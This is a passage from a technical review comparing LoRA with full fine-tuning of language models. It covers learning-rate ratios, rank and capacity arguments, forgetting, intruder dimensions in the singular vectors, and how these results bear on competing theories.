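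The searches may also have missed LoRA's best settings. Lee and colleagues fixed the multiplier at s = 1, partly because they took tuning s to be equivalent to tuning the learning rate. The result they cite, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, is narrower. It implies that, from the standard start under Adam, the path of the weights depends on the starting scale ε, the multiplier s and the learning rates η_A and η_B only through two combinations,

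η_A/ε and sεη_B.

Raising a shared learning rate increases both by the same factor, while raising s increases only the second. Tuning s is therefore equivalent to tuning B's learning rate separately, as LoRA+ does. Zhang, Li and colleagues support this distinction with a small simulation in which they reduced the multiplier from 16 to 1 and quadrupled the learning rate. Training followed a different path, because an exact match also requires A's starting values to be four times larger. The omission may not reduce accuracy much, though, since LoRA+ gained only 0.08 points in experiments by He and colleagues.

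### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would have to separate the effect of the starting factors' direction from that of their size. It could compare the standard start, the reversed start, PiSSA, LoRA-GA and LoRA-One, along with a version of each informed start that has the same singular values but random directions. For every start, the researchers would tune the two learning rates and the starting scale on separate validation data, because picking the highest test score from a grid search makes every method look slightly better than it is.

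Researchers would then train the model from each starting point for several lengths of time, up to the point where the loss stops improving. If the gaps between starting points close with longer training, the starting point affects only speed. If an informed start stays ahead of its random counterpart, its directions lead to a better solution.

Detecting such small gaps also takes more runs. In the Gemma experiments, the standard deviation between runs at a good learning rate was often around 0.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level would require about 16 runs per start instead of three. Lee and Lee needed about eight GPU-hours for one run of Llama-2-7B, so the 16 final runs would take about 125 GPU-hours per start, far less than the 1,058 they spent on a single curve of accuracy against batch size.

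## Whether LoRA learns what full fine-tuning learns

Most LoRA variants perform similarly once the learning rate is tuned, but this does not show how close any of them comes to full fine-tuning. LoRA could match full fine-tuning in three senses. It may score as well on the new task. It may have the same capacity, so that it can absorb as much from a large dataset. Or it may reach an equivalent solution, so that the two trained models also behave alike on inputs unrelated to the task.

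### Scores on instruction and reasoning data

The best evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning score equally comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through the Tulu 3 instruction dataset and through part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. They varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. They compared losses, which are less noisy than scores on generated answers.

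The loss fell along the same nearly straight line under full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. At lower ranks, LoRA followed this line at first and then improved more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner the lower the rank. Each curve shows the lowest loss at each step across all learning rates, so it may combine several runs. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be random variation.

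The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a fitted ratio of 9.8. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, the ratio seemed to be closer to 15, probably because B starts at zero and changes to A have little effect until B has grown.

Nobody has explained why the ratio is ten. A rough derivation by Thinking Machines gives n/(2·alpha), which is 64 for n = 4096 and their alpha of 32. The width analysis by Chen and colleagues implies a ratio proportional to √n, so a model four times as wide should have twice the ratio, but the fit showed no such trend.

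mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* is an independent check on a small scale. It trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 6,400 instructions, with a separate learning-rate search for each row of the table.

| Method | Matrices adapted | Best learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 1 | All | 0.00012 | 1.8489 |
| LoRA, r = 16 | All | 0.00022 | 1.8473 |
| LoRA, r = 256 | All | 0.00025 | 1.8457 |
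| LoRA, r = 256 | Feed-forward only | 0.00030 | 1.8491 |
| LoRA, r = 256 | Attention only | 0.00035 | 1.8548 |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 0.000025 | 1.8457 |

The tenfold ratio appears again at rank 256. The losses are weak evidence about the effect of rank, because rank 1 and full fine-tuning differ by only 0.003 on a test set of 100 examples. mlsquare also warns that the order of the methods changed during training.

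### Layers and batch size

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later users did the same. Thinking Machines found that this hurts performance. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, although both train about 250 million parameters. (The feed-forward layers process each position of the text separately and hold most of the network's weights.) Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones did not improve performance further. The same pattern held in a model that routes each word to a few of many expert sub-networks, and in reinforcement learning.

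Their explanation comes from the linearised account, in which the kernel that describes early training is a sum over layers. The layers with the most weights tend to contribute most of that sum, so LoRA can approximate the kernel of full fine-tuning only if it adapts those layers. This would explain why attention-only LoRA learned more slowly even on tiny datasets, where capacity should not matter.

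LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew in tests on 10,000 reasoning examples, and raising the rank did not help. With 32 examples per batch, the gap was small and shrank during training. Thinking Machines suspect that the product BA is harder to optimise than W on this dataset. Part of the reason could be that the update starts near zero. LoRA needs some steps to build up B, whatever the rank, and a larger batch leaves fewer steps in each pass through the data. No experiment has isolated this cause, and both methods did best with small batches anyway.

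When LoRA matches full fine-tuning step for step, it needs less arithmetic. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications and additions per position, while LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr because it never computes the full gradient. With N = 4096, LoRA needs 67% as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. This does not always make training faster. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that standard implementations of LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

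### Counting the information in the training signal

Thinking Machines explain why a rank-1 update can sometimes be enough by comparing the information in the training signal with what the adapter can store. They cite a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that networks can store about two bits per parameter. In supervised training, the total loss over the first pass through the data gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. This limit is often around one bit per token (a word or part of a word).

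Reinforcement learning provides far less. In the policy-gradient methods they used, each attempt at a problem contributes an update of the form

S × (reward − average reward for that problem),

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the attempt. Given the model and the attempt, S does not depend on which answers the reward favours. Everything the update reveals about the reward therefore passes through the single number in brackets. If this number can take K values, one attempt supplies at most log₂K bits, or about one bit when answers are marked right or wrong.

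In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, this gives about 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 update to all the model's matrices has about 3 million parameters. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as one can tell given the noise of reinforcement learning, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. On DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B progressed almost identically at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. With both methods, the model's solutions became longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

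mlsquare also found parity at rank 1, with Qwen3-1.7B and 50 training steps. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments with the company's own software, gives a third case. Over 500 steps on SmolLM3-3B, the rewards of rank-1 LoRA followed those of full fine-tuning, at ten times the learning rate.

The bit count shows that capacity should not be the obstacle. It does not explain why rank-one matrices contain a good update, when another family with 3 million parameters might not, or why gradient descent finds it. The real requirement may also be far below 320,000 bits, as the success of updates with 13 trained parameters suggests. Thinking Machines expect that low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from about 5.3 million attempts. This prediction would test the argument at scale and is still open.

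### Where LoRA learns less

A year earlier, Biderman and colleagues had obtained less favourable results. They trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code, on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and on two smaller question-and-answer sets, one for programming (73 million tokens) and one for mathematics (103 million). LoRA adapted every matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, with s = 2. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of the long runs and after four passes through the small sets. "Old abilities" is the average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

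| Training data | Measure | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| | Old abilities | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| | Old abilities | 63.7 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Programming questions | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| | Old abilities | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
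| Mathematics questions | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| | Old abilities | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 59.0 |

On the large datasets, full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA at every rank. It scored 21.8% after training on 4 billion tokens of code, about what LoRA at rank 256 scored after 20 billion. On the mathematical web pages, LoRA at rank 16 did not measurably improve on the 16.2% it scored after the first 0.25 billion tokens. On the small datasets, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. It scored 49.8% on programming, and full fine-tuning's best score at any training length was 49.7%, after eight passes through the data.

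Both teams adapted all layers, so the choice of layers does not explain the disagreement with Thinking Machines. It explains more about older comparisons that adapted only the attention layers.

The amount of data explains much of the difference in results. A rank-256 update to all of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, which could store 1.3 billion bits at two bits each. Twenty billion tokens contain up to about 20 billion bits. Thinking Machines accept that LoRA falls behind on datasets of this size, and their own experiments used smaller ones. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning when Biderman and colleagues trained on an earlier version of the Tulu dataset. Its best score on general knowledge was 50.9%, reached after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning's best was 50.7%, reached after two.

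But limited capacity cannot fully explain the gap. After 1 billion tokens of code, LoRA scored 14.3% and full fine-tuning 17.2%, although a rank-256 update should still have had room. A rank-64 update could store about four times the information in the programming questions, yet it trailed full fine-tuning by five points after four passes.

Learning rates probably account for part of this. In the long runs on code, Biderman and colleagues used 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at every rank. In their own sweeps on the small datasets, LoRA's best rate had been about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which agrees with the later work. A shared rate also hurts low ranks most. Under the rule of Chen and colleagues with a fixed multiplier, the best rate at rank 16 is about four times the best rate at rank 256, so the ordering by rank in the first row of the table may partly reflect how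 far the shared rate was from each rank's best. For the mathematical web pages, they used a higher rate for LoRA, 0.00004, and the gap was still nine points at rank 256. A better rate would probably narrow the gap on code without closing it, but nobody seems to have rerun the experiment.

The teams also disagree about how to set the multiplier, alpha. Biderman and colleagues found that rank 256 did much better with alpha = 512 than with alpha = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32 and could not improve on it. The results may differ because the teams used different optimisers.

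### Whether LoRA forgets less

In the same table, Llama-2-7B lost much less of its old abilities when trained on code with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, which is the benefit LoRA users often hope for. LoRA could have forgotten less merely because it learned less, so the fair comparison is between models with equal scores on the new task. At about 22% on HumanEval, the LoRA model trained on 20 billion tokens scored 61.7% on the old tests, and the fully fine-tuned model trained on 4 billion scored 59.9%. The difference was large for models trained on the programming questions, where LoRA scored 63.1% on the old tests and full fine-tuning 44.6%, with both at just under 50% on HumanEval. For the mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning gave the better combination of new learning and old abilities.

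For each method, these comparisons use only the learning rate that works best on the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied the rate and compared all the resulting models. When full fine-tuning of GPT-2 used the same optimiser as pretraining, then for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate was enough to make full fine-tuning forget less. They reproduced the earlier result when they kept only the best rate for each method. With Llama-2-7B, however, they tested only mathematics, where full fine-tuning had already looked better. Programming on a 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest case for LoRA, has not been tested this way.

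Results conflict on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that BERT lost 19.9% on earlier tasks under full fine-tuning and only 0.6% under LoRA, although LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. In their experiment, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks.

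### The rank of the change that full fine-tuning makes

Hu and colleagues proposed that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low intrinsic rank. Biderman and colleagues measured this rank for the long training runs on code by computing ΔW, the difference between the trained and pretrained weights. For a 4096 × 4096 query matrix near the end of the network, it took more than 1,500 singular directions to account for 90% of the squared size of ΔW. After only 0.25 billion tokens, the number needed across the network was already 10 to 100 times the ranks people usually give LoRA. It rose with further training and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices.

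This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, at least for continued pretraining, but it does not show that the task needs 1,500 directions. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of pure Gaussian noise needs about 2,090 directions to reach 90%, so a modest amount of useful change mixed with noise could give a similar count. Biderman and colleagues note that adding faint noise to a matrix produces much the same spectra, and that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning does not find them. Their optimiser may also raise the count, because it moves every weight by the same amount at each step, however small the gradient, which tends to spread the change over many directions.

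The contrast between rank and usefulness is even starker in reinforcement learning, where full fine-tuning makes a nearly full-rank change but LoRA matches it at rank 1. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed beyond a small tolerance, yet in the four models whose rank the paper reports, the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank in this strict sense counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so changed entries scattered across a matrix are enough to give it full rank.

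A better test is to keep only the strongest directions of ΔW and see whether the model still works. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps one direction per matrix and scales it up to the norm of the original ΔW. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), such rank-1 models reason almost as well as the fully trained ones. Because the direction is scaled up, the experiment shows that a good rank-1 update exists, but not that the other directions of ΔW did nothing. For example, a direction that holds a tenth of the squared norm of ΔW has to grow by a factor of 3.2.

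*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that control robots, both with only the top directions of each weight change and with those directions removed. In one model, reinforcement learning raised the score on one benchmark from 42.2 to 87.5. Keeping only the top four directions of each change gave 88.4, while keeping only the rest gave 53.8. On the other five benchmarks, the model without the top four directions did worse than before training. In a second robot model, the measured change also contained high-rank noise from low-precision arithmetic.

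Supervised fine-tuning behaves differently. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) kept the top 1% of directions, which is 41 for a matrix of width 4,096, and restored the original size. This preserved all the gains of on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns from a teacher model's word-by-word feedback on it, but substantially damaged a model trained on written solutions. Yet LoRA does well in supervised training at ranks of 41 and below. These experiments used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that LoRA finds a different solution from full fine-tuning rather than a trimmed version of the same one.

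### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the singular vectors of the weights. They computed the singular value decomposition of each matrix before and after fine-tuning, took the ten left singular vectors with the largest singular values afterwards, and measured the cosine between each of these and every singular vector of the pretrained matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its largest cosine, ignoring sign, fell below a threshold such as 0.5, and they summed the count over all of a model's matrices. Such vectors can exist because the space has many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine of only 1/64 with every vector in an orthogonal basis.

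Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders and only slightly adjusted the strong directions of W₀. LoRA put new directions among the strongest ones, even when it matched full fine-tuning on the task. On MultiNLI, for example, RoBERTa-base scored 87.0% with LoRA at rank 8 and 87.5% with full fine-tuning.

In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, they were common up to rank 16 and rare at rank 64 when alpha grew with the rank, but appeared at every rank when alpha stayed at 8. During training, an intruder's singular value grows and rises in the ordering, while its direction gradually changes. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did larger datasets at rank 8. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in LoRA models across several language tasks, and noted that the number of intruders in a layer poorly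 predicts their combined strength.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why the two methods differ. Suppose W₀ is an n by n matrix with singular values w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and one adds a single direction of strength θ at a random orientation. A new singular vector separates from the rest when θ exceeds 1/φ(z), where

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − wᵢ²)

and z lies slightly above w₁. If W₀ is itself random noise with a largest singular value of 2, the threshold is 1, so an added direction can break through at half the strength of the strongest existing one.

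LoRA concentrates its change in at most r directions and often crosses the threshold. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data spread the change over roughly 385 and 345 directions, and the strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to cross it. Experiments with artificial updates support this explanation. When Xie and Alanwar put a change of fixed size into one random direction, intruders appeared in every matrix. When they spread the change over 16 random directions, it had to be three times larger before intruders appeared. A change along the strongest directions of W₀ never produced any.

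The formula predicted the observed threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices in their main study. Assigning every matrix the median threshold of its own adapter does equally well, but requires measuring the thresholds first. The formula is more useful for predicting which matrices will have intruders. The proportion with intruders varies greatly between models. At rank 256, it was zero in OLMo-2 and 91% in Mistral-7B.

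### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

Across learning rates and training lengths on MultiNLI, the number of intruders in RoBERTa had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how much worse the model had become at its original task of predicting text. The correlation was 0.59 for Llama-2-7B, and intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. Because a higher learning rate and longer training could cause both intruders and forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training, leaving everything else unchanged.

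In Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and changed accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same reduction removed 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%. Intruders therefore seem to contain much of what the model learns at low rank.

As a control, they weakened a neighbouring pretrained direction, and forgetting increased. But weakening a pretrained direction damages the original model, while weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, which should reduce forgetting even if intruders were no different from the rest of the update. Shrinking the whole LoRA update would be a fairer control.

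Xie and Alanwar come closer to that test. They retrained Mistral-7B with a limit on the update's strength in each matrix, set from the thresholds, and cut forgetting by 62% without losing accuracy on the new task. A uniform reduction of the same average strength worked equally well within the noise, and simply halving the learning rate did somewhat better. In another experiment, they strengthened the update only in matrices above the threshold or only in those below it, keeping the total size of the change equal. Strengthening it above the threshold did far more damage in Mistral, but only about 1.5 times as much in Qwen and Llama. Both the location of the change and its overall strength therefore matter, and much of the forgetting blamed on LoRA may come from updates that are too strong.

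### The random seed

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI from five random seeds and found nearly the same number of intruders each time. Xie and Alanwar found that the matrices most prone to intruders were mostly the same from one seed to another. The random draw of A therefore does not determine whether LoRA develops intruders. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that separate runs agree on their strongest direction, although a stable count does not prove that the intruders point the same way in each run.

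All these seeds used the standard initialization at one scale, so the result does not extend to other initialization schemes. PiSSA, which starts with the strongest pretrained directions, produced many intruders. Training only B, with A frozen as a random matrix whose singular values all equal one, produced far fewer than ordinary LoRA. This suggests that the intruders come from training both factors together, which lets a direction grow in A and B at once.

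### What this means for the theories

A low-rank update can be enough even when full fine-tuning makes a high-rank change, so the singular values of full fine-tuning's ΔW are a poor guide to the rank LoRA needs. The view that adaptation needs only a small change is correct if it means that some good low-rank update exists, but it doesn't describe what full fine-tuning does. The idea that a task imposes few conditions and leaves a vast set of solutions fits best, because it allows two methods to reach equal scores with very different weights.

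This evidence weakens the linearised account, although the account does explain why LoRA should cover the large layers. If LoRA's kernel were a multiple of the full kernel and stayed fixed during training, the two trained networks would give the same outputs on every input, including ordinary pretraining text, and so would forget equally. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in RoBERTa models with nearly equal task accuracy, so either the noise in LoRA's kernel matters or training leaves the linearised regime. An update comparable in strength to the leading directions of W₀ also makes a first-order approximation doubtful.

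The measured ranks are consistent with the landscape account. Its theorems concern a loss with weight decay on A and B, and they allow training without weight decay to end at nearly full rank. They do not explain why the low-rank optimum should be as accurate as the high-rank one.

The best new evidence for the account based on growth from a near-zero start is an experiment that put no limit on LoRA's rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA at r = 768 in RoBERTa-base, where most of the matrices are 768 by 768, and measured a version of the effective rank. With alpha fixed at 8, LoRA's effective rank stayed below 50, while that of full fine-tuning was always above 400. Both methods could have reached any update, so LoRA's lower effective rank must come from how it trains. With alpha = 1,536, it rose above 100, so the speed of training also affects it.

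But the solvable models also lead to a stronger prediction, that LoRA converges to the best rank-r approximation of the change full fine-tuning would make. This prediction depends on there being a single correct change D, which language models do not seem to have. The same objection applies to informed starts designed to copy the first step of full fine-tuning. Copying that step may speed up training, but LoRA can do as well on the task without following the path of full fine-tuning.
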